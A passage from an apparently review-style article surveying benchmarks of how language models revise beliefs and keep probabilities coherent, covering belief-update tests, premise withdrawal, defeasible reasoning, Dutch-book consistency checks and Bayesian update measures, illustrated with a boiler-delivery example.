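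Two published transcripts show how a model can go wrong. In one, the right rule was that the middle number is either the highest or the lowest of the three. The model correctly worked out that 9, −3, −6 doesn't fit this rule. The triple was labeled NO, which is consistent with the rule, but the model treated it as evidence against the rule and struck the rule from its list, which left the list empty.

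The other is a circuit problem in which a voltage reading is corrected. The early readings showed no current through resistor R4 and no voltage across it. That ruled out a break in R4, because a broken resistor carries no current but does have a voltage across it. The correction then reported a voltage, which left a break in R4 as the only possible fault. The model misread the reference table as giving zero voltage for that fault and blamed R3. Xu and colleagues present this as a gap between what the model had worked out and what it answered. It could equally be a reading error, which exact-match scoring can't distinguish from a failure to revise.

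Three larger models, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus, also made substantial errors in a pilot with 135 Rule Discovery cases that included irrelevant comments. All three now have successors.

Failures also became more common when more turns separated the wrong evidence from its correction, or when more redundant evidence came after the answer was settled. This may be mostly an effect of conversation length rather than a problem with belief revision. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that three models' accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns of a dialogue to about 10% after turn 20. Even in dialogues whose questions never got harder, accuracy in late turns was only 10–14%, compared with 82–86% when a verified summary replaced the history. A test that delays the correction therefore needs a control of the same length without a correction.

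### Instructions help little and training helps a lot

The extra instructions in the table give the model the whole procedure, which is to keep a list of valid evidence, ignore opinions and guesses, drop any evidence that a correction replaces, and let excluded candidates return. Qwen2.5-7B improved with these instructions, most on the circuit cases where nothing changes. Qwen3.5-9B did slightly worse on four of the six measures, but differences this small could be due to chance with 100 to 200 cases per measure.

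*TurnFlow* (2026), which tests whether agents keep track of a user's situation over a conversation, found similarly modest effects in newer models. Reminders to track the state, running summaries and self-correction brought gains of 3.6–7.3%, and which technique helped depended on the model. Many of the failed cases became solvable when the researchers put all the same information into a single prompt, so the difficulty in those cases came more from following the information across the conversation than from the problem itself.

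Training worked much better. Xu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at the same question and becomes more likely to produce answers like the ones that scored best. They scored each answer by its Jaccard overlap with the oracle set. Training on Rule Discovery cut Qwen2.5-7B's average failure rate over the six measures from 98% to 15% with Jaccard as the reward, and to 25% with exact match. Under exact match, a set with one extra rule gets the same score as a completely wrong one, so the model has less to learn from.

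The test used different hidden rules and faults from those in training, and the gains from training on one task carried over to the other. Training on rules cut Qwen2.5-7B's Failed Stay rate on circuits from 99% to 6%. Training on circuits had a weaker effect on rules, where the model's Failed Update rate fell from 98% to 74%. Isolation improved even though the training cases contained no irrelevant comments. Scores on general tests of mathematics and knowledge hardly changed.

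This is good evidence that the models learned something more general than a set of answers. But in both tasks the model checks a list of candidates against the evidence and prints the consistent ones in a fixed format, so the transfer doesn't show that a trained model would handle the boiler any better.

### Facts and rules in place of a list

Listing every hypothesis is practical only when there are few of them. The test maker can instead give the model facts and rules in plain language and ask whether a conclusion follows. *ReviseQA*, a 2025 benchmark by Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona, adds or removes facts and rules at each turn and asks about the conclusion again. An edit might replace "delivery takes five days" with "delivery takes nine days", after which "the boiler arrives by 10 March" is no longer true. Since each edit is explicit, the gold answer depends only on what follows logically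 from the current statements.

*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on all 930 of the benchmark's verified scenarios, each with seven edits. The score, accuracy@k, is the share of scenarios in which the model answers correctly after each of the first k edits. GPT-4o, the strongest of the five, scored 48% for two edits and 16% for seven. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 13% to 1% over the same range.

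Accuracy@k has to fall as k grows unless the model makes no new mistakes, so the steep decline in these figures doesn't show that GPT-4o gets worse at revising as the edits accumulate. If GPT-4o had the same independent chance of being right at every turn, 48% for two edits would imply 69% per turn and only 7% for all seven. It did better than that, perhaps because some scenarios are easier than others throughout. The scores do show that it seldom gets through seven edits without an error.

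He and colleagues also built a modern system similar to Doyle's truth maintenance system. When it passed GPT-4o only the current premises behind the conclusion, the scores rose to 63% and 35%. Tracking the premises is therefore part of the difficulty, but the model often drew the wrong conclusion even when given the right premises.

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) uses rules that allow exceptions, such as "birds fly". A program represents the rules as a graph, follows the paths from the subject to the conclusion, and returns yes, no or unknown depending on which paths an exception blocks. Invented words such as "Kitylu" replace the names of real things, because a model that already knows penguins don't fly could give the right answer without reasoning.

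In the task built on chains of such rules, models answered two questions after each update: whether the conclusion held, and whether the update strengthened or weakened it. GPT-5.1 was right about the conclusion 97% of the time when an update supported what it already believed, but only 3.5% of the time when an update defeated it. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95% of the defeating updates as weakening, yet gave the right conclusion after only 20% of them. On a simpler task, in which members of a class inherit its properties, GPT-5-mini showed almost no such gap, so it may have more trouble with the kind of rule used in the chains than with giving up beliefs in general. Extended reasoning reduced Qwen3-32B's gap between supporting and defeating updates from 67 percentage points to 1.

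Some models also make the opposite mistake and change answers they should keep. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly changed its answer after 36% of updates that were irrelevant to the conclusion, while GPT-5.1 did so after fewer than 1%. A test with only irrelevant updates would have ranked GPT-5.1 near the top and missed its tendency to keep answers it should change.

### What the model is told in advance

Closed worlds give exact answers without human graders or an LLM judge, and a program can generate new cases without limit. A benchmark can therefore use new cases to test models that saw the old ones in training. Sadhu and colleagues drew 20 fresh sets of cases and found that no model's scores differed significantly between them.

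The drawback is that the model gets a lot of help. BeliefTrack gives it every hypothesis, specifies what counts as evidence, labels each correction as a correction, and for some turns even states what each rule predicts. The household's assistant doesn't get this help. The user just mentions that delivery takes nine days, and the assistant has to realise that this affects the arrival date and the installer. A good score in a closed world is therefore weak evidence that a model would notice the conflict at home, and no evidence that it would tell the user, because the required answer is only a list.

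The line between evidence and noise is also much sharper than in ordinary conversation. The most damaging irrelevant comments in BeliefTrack were confident assertions of a wrong hypothesis, such as those beginning "I am certain that the correct hypothesis is". A model should ignore these in the test, but in real life a confident statement from someone in a position to know is often the best evidence available. Xu and colleagues warn that a model that filters too much may stop responding to legitimate feedback. An assistant that gave up old information only when someone announced a correction could pass BeliefTrack and still send the installer on 9 March.

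## When a premise is withdrawn: which conclusions fall and which stand

BeliefTrack's corrections always replace one piece of evidence with another. Information can also be withdrawn without a replacement, as when the supplier takes back its five-day delivery estimate and doesn't give a new one. The assistant should then stop relying on the estimate, without concluding that delivery will take longer or shorter than five days. The AGM model calls this contraction. The boiler may or may not arrive on 8 March, so the installer's visit on the 9th has lost its only support. The old boiler still has to be off that day because the gas inspector is coming.

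An assistant that keeps the installer on the 9th under-revises, and one that tells the household to leave the old boiler running over-revises. To measure the two errors separately, a tester can ask the same question before and after the change. Dhanda (2026), in *DeltaLogic*, does this with short logic problems and counts only the cases in which the model's first answer was right. If y₀ and y₁ are the gold answers before and after, and a₀ and a₁ are the model's answers, the two error rates are:

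- **Inertia** (under-revision) = P(a₁ = a₀ | y₁ ≠ y₀, a₀ = y₀), how often the model repeats an answer that should have changed.
- **Over-flip** (over-revision) = P(a₁ ≠ a₀ | y₁ = y₀, a₀ = y₀), how often it changes an answer that should have stayed.

BeliefTrack's Failed Stay and Failed Update rates are less specific, since any wrong answer counts towards them.

A test needs both cases where the conclusion falls and cases where it stands. If the withdrawn premise is always the conclusion's only support, the right answer always changes from "true" to "unknown", and a model that answers "unknown" after every withdrawal gets full marks without using the remaining evidence. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in Dhanda's experiment, answered "uncertain" after every edit and so got every case of removed support right.

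In the cases where Dhanda's test expects the answer to stay the same, the edit only adds an irrelevant fact. Park and colleagues point out that the right answer becomes "unknown" whenever *DeltaLogic* removes support, and that the benchmark by Helwe and colleagues removes premises only when the answer should change. Neither benchmark would catch an assistant that forgets about the gas inspection when it hears that the installer has cancelled.

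### Two reasons for one answer

Park and colleagues' own study, from November 2026, includes the missing cases. The model receives some evidence and answers a question. The tester then withdraws part of the evidence and asks the same question again, with the original evidence and the model's first answer still in the conversation. A program computes the correct answer twice, first from all the evidence and then from what remains after the withdrawal. A case is answer-preserving if the two correct answers are the same and answer-changing if they differ.

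In the simplest task, the model chooses one of three candidates. The rule is to take the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. The tester then withdraws the statement "B has priority":

| Case | Scores | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer-preserving | A 7, B 9, C 5 | B, by priority | B, by score |
| Answer-changing | A 9, B 7, C 5 | B, by priority | A, by score |

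The two cases differ only in who has which score. The message is the same in both, so the message alone doesn't determine whether a model should change its answer.

The researchers tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nearly all the models' first answers were right. After the withdrawal, the models were right in 93.1% of the answer-changing cases. They were right in only 46.7% of the answer-preserving cases, and in more than half of those cases they gave up a candidate who still had the best score.

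Few of the models were close to that 46.7% average. OLMo-2-7B, OLMo-3-7B and Mistral-7B kept the right answer in at most 5.4% of cases and Qwen3-14B in 17%, while Llama-3.1-8B did so in 91% and Qwen3-32B in 98%. Size doesn't fully explain these differences, because Llama-3.1-8B is smaller than Qwen3-14B.

The lowest scores seem to come from a specific misunderstanding. A model that treats withdrawing B's priority as removing B from consideration, and so picks the better of the other two, will get every answer-preserving case wrong and every answer-changing case right. OLMo-3-7B scored 0.2% on answer-preserving cases and 98.9% on answer-changing ones. Some of the models' written explanations show the same mistake. In one case, candidate S had 837 points and X had 774, and after S lost priority, two Gemma 3 models chose X because it had "the highest score at 774". A model that makes this mistake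 would get almost full marks on a test with only answer-changing cases.

### Harder tasks and brief reasoning

The other three datasets are adapted from older benchmarks. In bAbI, Mary moves to the kitchen and then to the garden, and the model has to say where she is after the tester withdraws one of the reports. FOLIO and ProofWriter contain logic problems whose answers are true, false or unknown. ProofWriter is the closest to the boiler example. In one of its illustrations, Anne is blue and kind, and both blue people and kind people are quiet. If the tester withdraws "Anne is blue", it still follows that she is quiet, because she is kind.

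The table shows average accuracy in percent. "Direct" means the model gave only an answer, and "reasoned" means it wrote a brief reason first.

| Task | First answer | Should stay, direct | Should stay, reasoned | Should change, direct | Should change, reasoned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Priority | 100 | 47 | 75 | 93 | 92 |
| bAbI | 76 | 65 | 80 | 56 | 80 |
| FOLIO | 63 | 31 | 54 | 81 | 81 |
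| ProofWriter | 53 | 29 | 41 | 42 | 58 |

The low ProofWriter scores partly reflect difficulty with the logic itself, since the models got barely half the problems right before any premise was withdrawn. Park and colleagues scored the second answer whether or not the first was right, a problem that Dhanda's error rates avoid. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* that scoring against gold answers generally mixes up a model's ability to solve the task with its consistency. The drop in accuracy from the first answer to the second is a better guide here. When the answer should have stayed the same, direct accuracy fell by 53 points on the priority task, 32 on FOLIO, 24 on ProofWriter and 12 on bAbI.

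On FOLIO, the models did better on cases where withdrawing a premise changed the answer than on the original questions. The right answer in these cases is always "unknown", so a model can be correct without working out the problem. The evidence from FOLIO is also limited because the 500 base cases are variants of only 24 original problems, with new names, reordered premises or a negated conclusion.

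Writing a brief reason helped most where the answer should stay the same. Qwen3-14B went from 17% to 97.5% on the priority task, though OLMo-2-7B and Mistral-7B stayed below 14%. Where the answer should change, a low score doesn't always mean that the model kept its old answer. On one ProofWriter problem, Qwen3-32B correctly noted in its written reason that the statement could no longer be derived, then answered "false" instead of "unknown". This is like telling the household that the boiler won't arrive on 8 March, when all anyone knows is that the estimate has been withdrawn.

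### Reminders and training

Park and colleagues tried reminding five of the models what withdrawal means, with instructions such as "Keep the previous answer if it is still supported." Instructions to judge from the remaining evidence raised direct accuracy on answer-preserving cases by an average of 3.2 points over the four tasks, while general advice to read carefully and answer accurately raised it by 1.4. On the priority task, the gains were 8.6 and 7.0 points respectively, so most of the benefit there may have come from simply asking the models to be careful.

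Training worked far better. The researchers trained the same five models separately for each task, using 500 to 1,000 examples with the correct second answers. Average accuracy on answer-preserving cases rose from 55% to 99% on the priority task and reached almost 100% on bAbI, 77% on ProofWriter and 57% on FOLIO.

Little of this carried over to other tasks. Models trained only on the priority task gained 6.0 points on FOLIO's answer-preserving cases, 5.8 on bAbI's and 2.0 on ProofWriter's. Most of the FOLIO gain came from one model, Gemma3-4B, which improved by 23 points. The other four gained less than 2 on average, and Llama-3.1-8B got worse. Training on BeliefTrack's rules transferred much better to its circuits, but those two tasks share a procedure. Park and colleagues' tasks have little in common except the withdrawal of a premise, so they are a harder test of whether a model has learned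 to look for the support that remains. These results suggest that the models mostly haven't learned to do so.

### What blocking attention can reveal

The researchers also tried to find out what information the models were using. Language models use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier parts of a text as they process each new part. The researchers blocked attention from the last position of the input, where the model starts its answer, to the evidence, the model's earlier answer, or both.

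On the priority task, hiding the earlier answer changed accuracy on answer-preserving cases by less than 1 point, while hiding the evidence lowered it by 12 points. This suggests that the models weren't just reacting to their own earlier answer. The effects varied a lot between tasks, though. Hiding both made almost no difference on FOLIO but lowered accuracy by nearly 40 points on bAbI.

A model may have used the hidden text even if the effect is small, because the positions before the last one still had access to everything and may already have passed the information along. The later words of the answer also had access to everything. The comparison runs began from separately generated first answers, which may account for some of the differences. So when a model keeps the right answer, these experiments can't establish whether it reconsidered the remaining evidence or reached the answer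 another way.

### Some tests find the opposite error

Dhanda's results suggest the opposite. Qwen3-4B repeated its old answer in 60% of the cases where it should have changed and never changed an answer needlessly. Phi-4-mini made both errors, repeating old answers at a rate of 20% and changing answers needlessly at a rate of 10%. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B was right every time a new premise supported the conclusion, but wrong every time the conclusion lost its support or a new fact defeated it. Each model was tested on only 20 or 30 problems, so these percentages are based on few cases.

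The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Park and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B, which was right in every answer-changing case of the priority task but in only 15% of those in ProofWriter. A model doesn't necessarily have a fixed tendency to revise too much or too little, so testing it on only one kind of problem can be misleading.

An older and larger study, *Belief Revision: The Adaptability of Large Language Models Reasoning* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024), also found that models revise too little. It introduced Belief-R, a dataset based on a 1989 experiment by the psychologist Ruth Byrne. People read that a student will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has one. They conclude that she will study late. If they also read that she will study late if the library stays open, many no longer draw the conclusion, because the library might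 close. Psychologists call this the suppression of an inference. If they instead read that she will study late if she has textbooks to read, they keep the conclusion, because the textbooks are just another reason to go.

Belief-R has 1,074 "update" items like the one about opening hours and 670 "maintain" items like the one about textbooks. The model chooses between the conclusion, its opposite, and "may or may not". The combined score, BREU, is the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of item. The researchers tested about 30 models, and most of the smaller ones got almost no update items right. Some of the larger models did as follows when they answered directly, with two fixed strategies added for comparison:

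| System | Update (%) | Maintain (%) | BREU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 17 | 87 | 52 |
| Llama-3 70B | 11 | 92 | 52 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 20 | 83 | 51 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 35 | 37 | 36 |
| Always keep the conclusion | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Always "may or may not" | 100 | 0 | 50 |

The best models scored barely higher than a system that never revises anything. Wilie and colleagues also found that models that did better on one kind of item usually did worse on the other. We would expect this if models differ mainly in how readily they answer "may or may not", and hardly at all in their ability to tell the two kinds apart. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference on average.

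However, a model can fail the update items by following classical logic. In that logic, "if she has an essay, she will study late" and "she has an essay" imply that she will study late, whatever other conditions anyone adds. The test question is what "necessarily had to follow" from the premises, so a model that takes it literally will keep the conclusion every time and score 0% on updates. Most human annotators answered the same question with "may or may not", so the low scores show that the models depart from the ordinary human reading. They are much weaker evidence that the models can't revise a belief.

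### Does an exception have one right effect?

Byrne's example works because people treat everyday rules as having unstated conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes such reasoning as giving real but tentative support to a conclusion, which further information can defeat. For example, a household might reason that its supplier usually delivers in five days, so the boiler will arrive on 8 March. If a neighbour then mentions waiting nine days, the household should probably be less confident, but it's hard to say whether it should drop the date.

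Some datasets therefore ask about the direction of the effect instead of the final verdict. Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Thinking Like a Skeptic*, extended three existing collections of inferences with evidence that strengthens or weakens them. Allaway and McKeown (2025), in *Evaluating Defeasible Reasoning in LLMs with DEFREASING*, generated about 95,000 questions from some 8,000 rules about animals. In one set, the model reads that cats sleep in trees and that a Wumox, an invented animal, is a cat. It then has to say how some further information affects the conclusion that Wumoxes sleep in trees:

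| Further information | Gold answer |
| --- | --- |
| Leopards are cats, and they sleep in trees | More likely |
| Koalas are not cats, and they sleep in trees | More likely |
| Cheetahs are cats, and they do not sleep in trees | Less likely |
| Dogs are not cats, and they do not sleep in trees | No impact |
| Cats sleep in beds | No impact |

None of the 12 models did well on all five kinds. The best overall F1 score was about 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, with the three possible answers weighted equally. Llama 3 was right on nearly every question like the one about leopards but almost none like the one about dogs. GPT-4o was right on every question like the one about dogs but on under 1% of the simplest ones like the one about leopards. Like the models in Belief-R, each seemed biased toward one answer.

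The gold answers come from earlier studies of how people reason, so Allaway and McKeown had two language researchers answer 390 of the questions. The two agreed with each other 82% of the time and with the gold answers 79% of the time. They sometimes found the comparison in the koala questions irrelevant. Learning that weasels eat rabbits, for example, doesn't make it more likely that a kind of hawk does. When an invented animal replaced the koala, both researchers answered "no impact" every time, which disagreed with the gold answer.

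Allaway and McKeown then changed the gold answer for those questions to match the annotators. GPT-4o's accuracy on them rose from 0% to almost 100%, while Llama 3's fell from over 88% to almost 0%. This change in what counted as support also made Zephyr the top model overall, in place of Llama 3.

Exceptions also divided the annotators. In the dataset, "moose that have lost their teeth do not have teeth" counts as evidence against the rule that moose have teeth. A person can reasonably reply that these moose are a special case and not evidence about moose in general. The two annotators agreed on only 40% of the questions about exceptions among real animals, although only ten of the rules went to both of them. They always agreed when the exceptions involved invented animals, so the disagreement seems to come from what people know about the animals rather than the form of the argument.

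The right answer can also depend on whether a conclusion must follow deductively or only be reasonable to infer. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tests this with pairs of questions. Given "cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat", it is reasonable to infer that Chuck is cute, but this doesn't follow deductively because the rule allows exceptions. It would follow if the first premise were "all cats are cute". A benchmark that doesn't state which standard it uses may mark a model wrong for applying the other one.

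Belief-R had five people answer each question and kept only the questions on which at least four agreed. This removed about 35% of the questions and raised agreement from 0.57 to 0.70, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The remaining gold answers are more reliable, and disagreement among people can't explain a model's score of 17% on them. But the filter also removes the cases on which reasonable people differ, and the neighbour's nine-day wait may well be one. For such cases, a test could give credit according to how many people chose each answer, or accept any answer that expresses the uncertainty. Park and colleagues avoid the difficulty by stating the rule for choosing a candidate in full, but this makes their task less like ordinary conversation.

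### Newer models

The largest model Park and colleagues tested has 32 billion parameters, and the largest Dhanda tested have about 4 billion. Neither study includes a closed model from a leading company, so there are no results on withdrawn premises for the strongest models of late 2026.

The nearest evidence comes from the chains of rules in Sadhu and colleagues' test, where GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini usually kept conclusions that new facts had defeated. GPT-5-mini recognised most of these updates as weakening the conclusion, but that kind of success may depend on the order of the questions. In the standard version, the model says whether the conclusion holds before it says what the update did. When the researchers reversed the order for some of the open models, Gemma-4-31B's rate of recognising a defeating update fell from 97% to 26%. *ArgGYM* (2026), which splits reasoning with exceptions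 into twelve kinds of task, including revision, likewise found that models often recovered large parts of an argument's structure without solving the whole problem.

The strongest models would probably do well on the priority task, since Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B got at least 97% of both kinds of case right when they wrote a brief reason. It is less clear that they would do well on ProofWriter, where Qwen3-32B kept the right answer in only 49% of the answer-preserving cases even when it wrote a reason. Longer reasoning might close the gap, as it nearly did for the same model in Sadhu and colleagues' test, but GPT-5-mini also reasons before it answers and still kept most of its defeated conclusions.

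## Whether answers and probabilities fit together

Most of the tests so far ask for a definite answer, such as a location, a candidate or "unknown", but an assistant often can't be that definite. If it thinks the boiler has an 80% chance of arriving by 8 March, bad news about the delivery should lower that probability and the probability that the installer can start on the 9th. A tester can check whether the probabilities fit together before the news and whether they change by the right amount after it.

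### Checks that need no new information

The tester asks related questions in separate conversations. The AI system should give the same probability that a boiler will arrive "by 8 March" and "no later than 8 March". Its probabilities that the boiler will and won't arrive by then should add up to 100%. A boiler that arrives by 8 March has also arrived by 10 March, so the earlier date can't be more likely than the later one. Conditional checks link three answers. If the system gives the boiler an 80% chance of arriving on time, and the installer a 90% chance of coming on the 9th if it does, the chance it gives for both happening should be 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%.

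These checks don't require knowing when the boiler will really arrive, so they suit forecasts of events that haven't happened yet. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed them for language models in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), and Paleka and colleagues followed with *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues report in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) that this work found larger models broke most rules of logic and probability less often, but that GPT-4 was no better than GPT-3.5 on checks that involved new evidence. Size and consistency were less closely linked in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024), which checked entailment between plain answers. Claude 1.2 was the most accurate and most coherent model in that study, against the general trend among the Claude models.

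*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) asked each model the same question many times, using questions that left no room for ambiguity or indifference. Frontier models rarely gave incompatible answers, but models that researchers had trained further on narrow data to study an unwanted trait often did. Probabilities are a harder test, because a model can say "probably" every time while the probability it gives varies from 60% to 80%.

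### How incoherent probabilities lose money

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked Qwen2.5-32B for the chance that a Democrat wins the 2028 US presidential election, and separately for the chance that someone else wins. The model answered 60% and 50%. These add up to 110%, but they should add up to 100% because exactly one of the two outcomes will happen.

If the model is willing to bet at its own odds, it will pay $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if a Democrat wins, and $0.50 for a ticket that pays $1 if anyone else wins. A trader who sells it both tickets collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whoever wins, so the model is certain to lose $0.10. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and traders call the sure profit arbitrage. If the two probabilities added up to less than 100%, the trader would buy both tickets from the model instead. A Dutch book exists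 exactly when the probabilities break the basic axioms of probability.

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the following answers in separate conversations:

| Check | Questions | Answers | Trader's sure profit per $1 ticket |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphrase | At least 1,000 deaths in direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027; a death toll of four figures | 3%; 10% | $0.07 |
| Negation | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026; it does not | 35%; 88% | $0.23 |
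| Entailment | Russia controls at least 75% of Donbass at the end of October 2026; at least 70% | 80%; 60% | At least $0.20 |

Filbry and colleagues tested three models on ten scenarios for each of these checks. When the models answered the related questions in separate conversations, almost every combination of model and check produced violations more than half the time. When the questions came in one conversation, with the earlier answers in view, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. The researchers conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but don't carry the same beliefs from one conversation to the next.

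That conclusion is plausible, but two features of the test inflate the violation rates. First, any deviation counts as a violation, because a trader can multiply the stakes to make even a small gap expensive. A model that gives 60% to an event and 41% to its opposite fails just as badly as one that gives 35% and 88%. Second, the researchers used a setting that can produce different answers to the same question, so some violations may be random variation. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that repeated judgments of the same event varied in older models, especially for events of middling probability. Repeating each question word for word would show how large this effect is.

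Some of the paired questions also aren't equivalent. One pair asks whether courts will "block" restrictions on mail-in ballots and whether they will "strike down" the restrictions. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so Qwen2.5-32B's answers of 70% and 60% may be coherent. Another pair asks whether Elon Musk will be "removed" as head of Tesla before 2027 and whether he will still hold the job on 1 January, but he could also resign.

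For the household, consistency across separate conversations matters more than consistency within one. In a single conversation, a model can subtract its last answer from 100 without having a stable view of the delivery. An assistant that does this may still tell the household on Monday that the boiler will probably come on time, and on Tuesday that it will probably be late.

### How far new evidence should move a belief

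Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / [P(E | H) P(H) + P(E | not H) P(not H)]

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The result, P(H | E), is the posterior.

Suppose the assistant isn't sure which of two couriers has the boiler. It gives an 80% chance to the five-day courier and 20% to the nine-day one. On 7 March the tracking page shows the boiler still at a distant depot. This would happen in 10% of five-day deliveries and 60% of nine-day ones. The posterior for the five-day courier is then

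(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.20 = 40%.

A tester can give a model the 80%, the 10% and the 60% and check whether it answers 40%. Alternatively, the tester can ask the model for all four numbers, in separate questions, and check whether they agree. If the model gives the same prior and likelihoods but a posterior of 65%, that posterior is 25 points higher than its other answers imply. This second test works for questions with no known answer, such as most forecasts. However, it can't show which of the four numbers is wrong, and all of them may be wrong even if they agree.

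The rule for revision allows smaller changes in belief here than in the logical postulates, where new information usually makes a belief true or false outright. For example, the depot report halves the probability without contradicting anything.

### The Martingale Score

He and colleagues introduced the Martingale Score in December 2025 because they wanted a measure that needs neither a correct posterior nor stated likelihoods. It relies on the fact that a Bayesian reasoner expects its next change in belief to be zero on average. In the boiler example, the chance of seeing the boiler at the distant depot is 0.08 + 0.12 = 20%, and seeing it there would lower the assistant's belief from 80% to 40%. The other 80% of the time, the boiler is somewhere else and the belief rises to 90%. The average is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 90% = 80%, the same as the starting belief. In symbols, E[Δb | b = p] = 0 for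 every prior p, where b is the prior and Δb is the change from prior to posterior. A quantity with this property is called a martingale.

The score is the slope of the straight line that best predicts the change from the prior over many questions:

M = Σ (Δbᵢ − mean of Δb)(bᵢ − mean of b) / Σ (bᵢ − mean of b)²

If M is 0.1, a prior 10 points higher goes with a change 1 point higher. A positive score means beliefs tend to move further towards the side they already favoured, which the researchers call belief entrenchment. A score of zero doesn't prove that a reasoner is Bayesian, because a model that raised every belief by 10 points would also score zero, even though its changes would be entirely predictable.

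The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject had positive scores. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for the Reddit posts. Each score covers a single step of reasoning, so the effect can build up over a long answer. Instructions to think critically made almost no difference on average. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero. On forecasting questions, predictions tended to be less accurate in setups with scores further from zero.

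Random errors in measuring the prior lower the score. If a measured prior is too high by u, the measured change is too low by u, so high priors appear to fall and low ones appear to rise. For an ideal reasoner with independent errors, the expected slope is −Var(u) / (Var(b) + Var(u)) instead of zero, where b is the true prior. If the true priors have a standard deviation of 20 points and the errors one of 5, the slope is −25/425, or about −0.06. This is larger in magnitude than the average forecasting score, so these errors could hide entrenchment, although they couldn't create it. Errors that shift the prior and the posterior equally mostly cancel out.

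The way the study measures beliefs is a bigger problem. An LLM judge, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and assigned a probability after each step. It was told to give its own assessment "as an independent third-party observer", so the score may reflect how the reasoning affects a reader rather than how confident the model was. If the judge adjusts its probabilities too little at each step, they will keep moving gradually in one direction as the argument goes on, and the score will be positive even if the model reasoned well. GPT-4o's probabilities correlated at 0.72 and 0.88 with those of two human raters, on about 20 questions each, but people following the same instructions may also adjust too little.

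Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, do without the judge by reading the probabilities of multiple-choice answers directly from the model. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in its context. Its average probabilities should have stayed the same, because these answers added no new information about the world, but they drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The drift mostly disappeared when the prompt began with five answers that the model had given independently.

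Neither study gives the model new facts. In the experiments by He and colleagues, beliefs change only because the model keeps reasoning, so the scores are weak evidence about how the model would respond to a notice from the supplier.

### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

Imran and colleagues compare each update with the one implied by the model's own likelihoods. They use the logarithm of the odds, because Bayes' rule then amounts to adding the log of the likelihood ratio. In the boiler example, the expected change is log(0.1/0.6) = −1.79. A model that moved from 80% to 65% would have changed by only −0.77, or 43% of the expected amount. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the expected and observed changes over many cases. One case is how much the statement "I prefer reading social observers" raises the probability that the speaker's favourite author is Jane Austen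 rather than Shakespeare.

Among models trained only to predict text, the coefficient rose with model size, from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters. But a correlation doesn't measure the size of the updates, so a model that always moved half as far as it should would score a perfect 1. The researchers therefore also report the slope, which was between 0.30 and 0.48 for the ten models they list, meaning that all of them moved too little by their own standards.

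### What reasoning and code change

The paper that found the Dutch books also tests updating, with one task for each kind of comparison. In 20 Questions, Filbry and colleagues have the model identify one of 40 animals by asking yes-or-no questions. After each answer, the model rates how well every animal fits all the answers so far. The researchers separately ask the model how likely each single answer would be for a given animal, multiply these likelihoods, and compare the result with the model's overall rating of that animal. The test measures whether the ratings agree with the model's own likelihoods, not whether the model is right that, for example, otters swim.

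ProteinWorld tests a model's probabilities against an external correct answer. A program generates eight kinds of protein, with made-up names and known statistical properties, and six experiments that measure those properties. The model receives all the distributions, a prior and the results so far, and returns a probability for each protein. In the simple version, a formula gives the exact posterior. In the hard version, the properties depend on each other in ways that rule out an exact formula, so the researchers estimate the posterior by simulation.

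The error measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all hypotheses of c × log(c/m), where c is the correct probability and m is the model's. It is zero when the two distributions match and becomes very large when the model gives almost no probability to a hypothesis that is still possible. That is a serious mistake under Bayes' rule, because no later evidence can raise a probability of exactly zero.

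Without reasoning, all five models tested made large errors after a few experiments in both tasks. They ended up giving the right animal or protein a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal reasoner that chose its own experiments. In one simple case with four proteins, a measurement was about 29 times as likely if the protein was Xylocorein as if it was Nebulase, and it practically ruled out the other two. The correct posterior was 96.7% for Xylocorein and 3.3% for Nebulase. Gemma 4 31B also favoured Xylocorein, but gave it 64.3% and Nebulase 35.7%.

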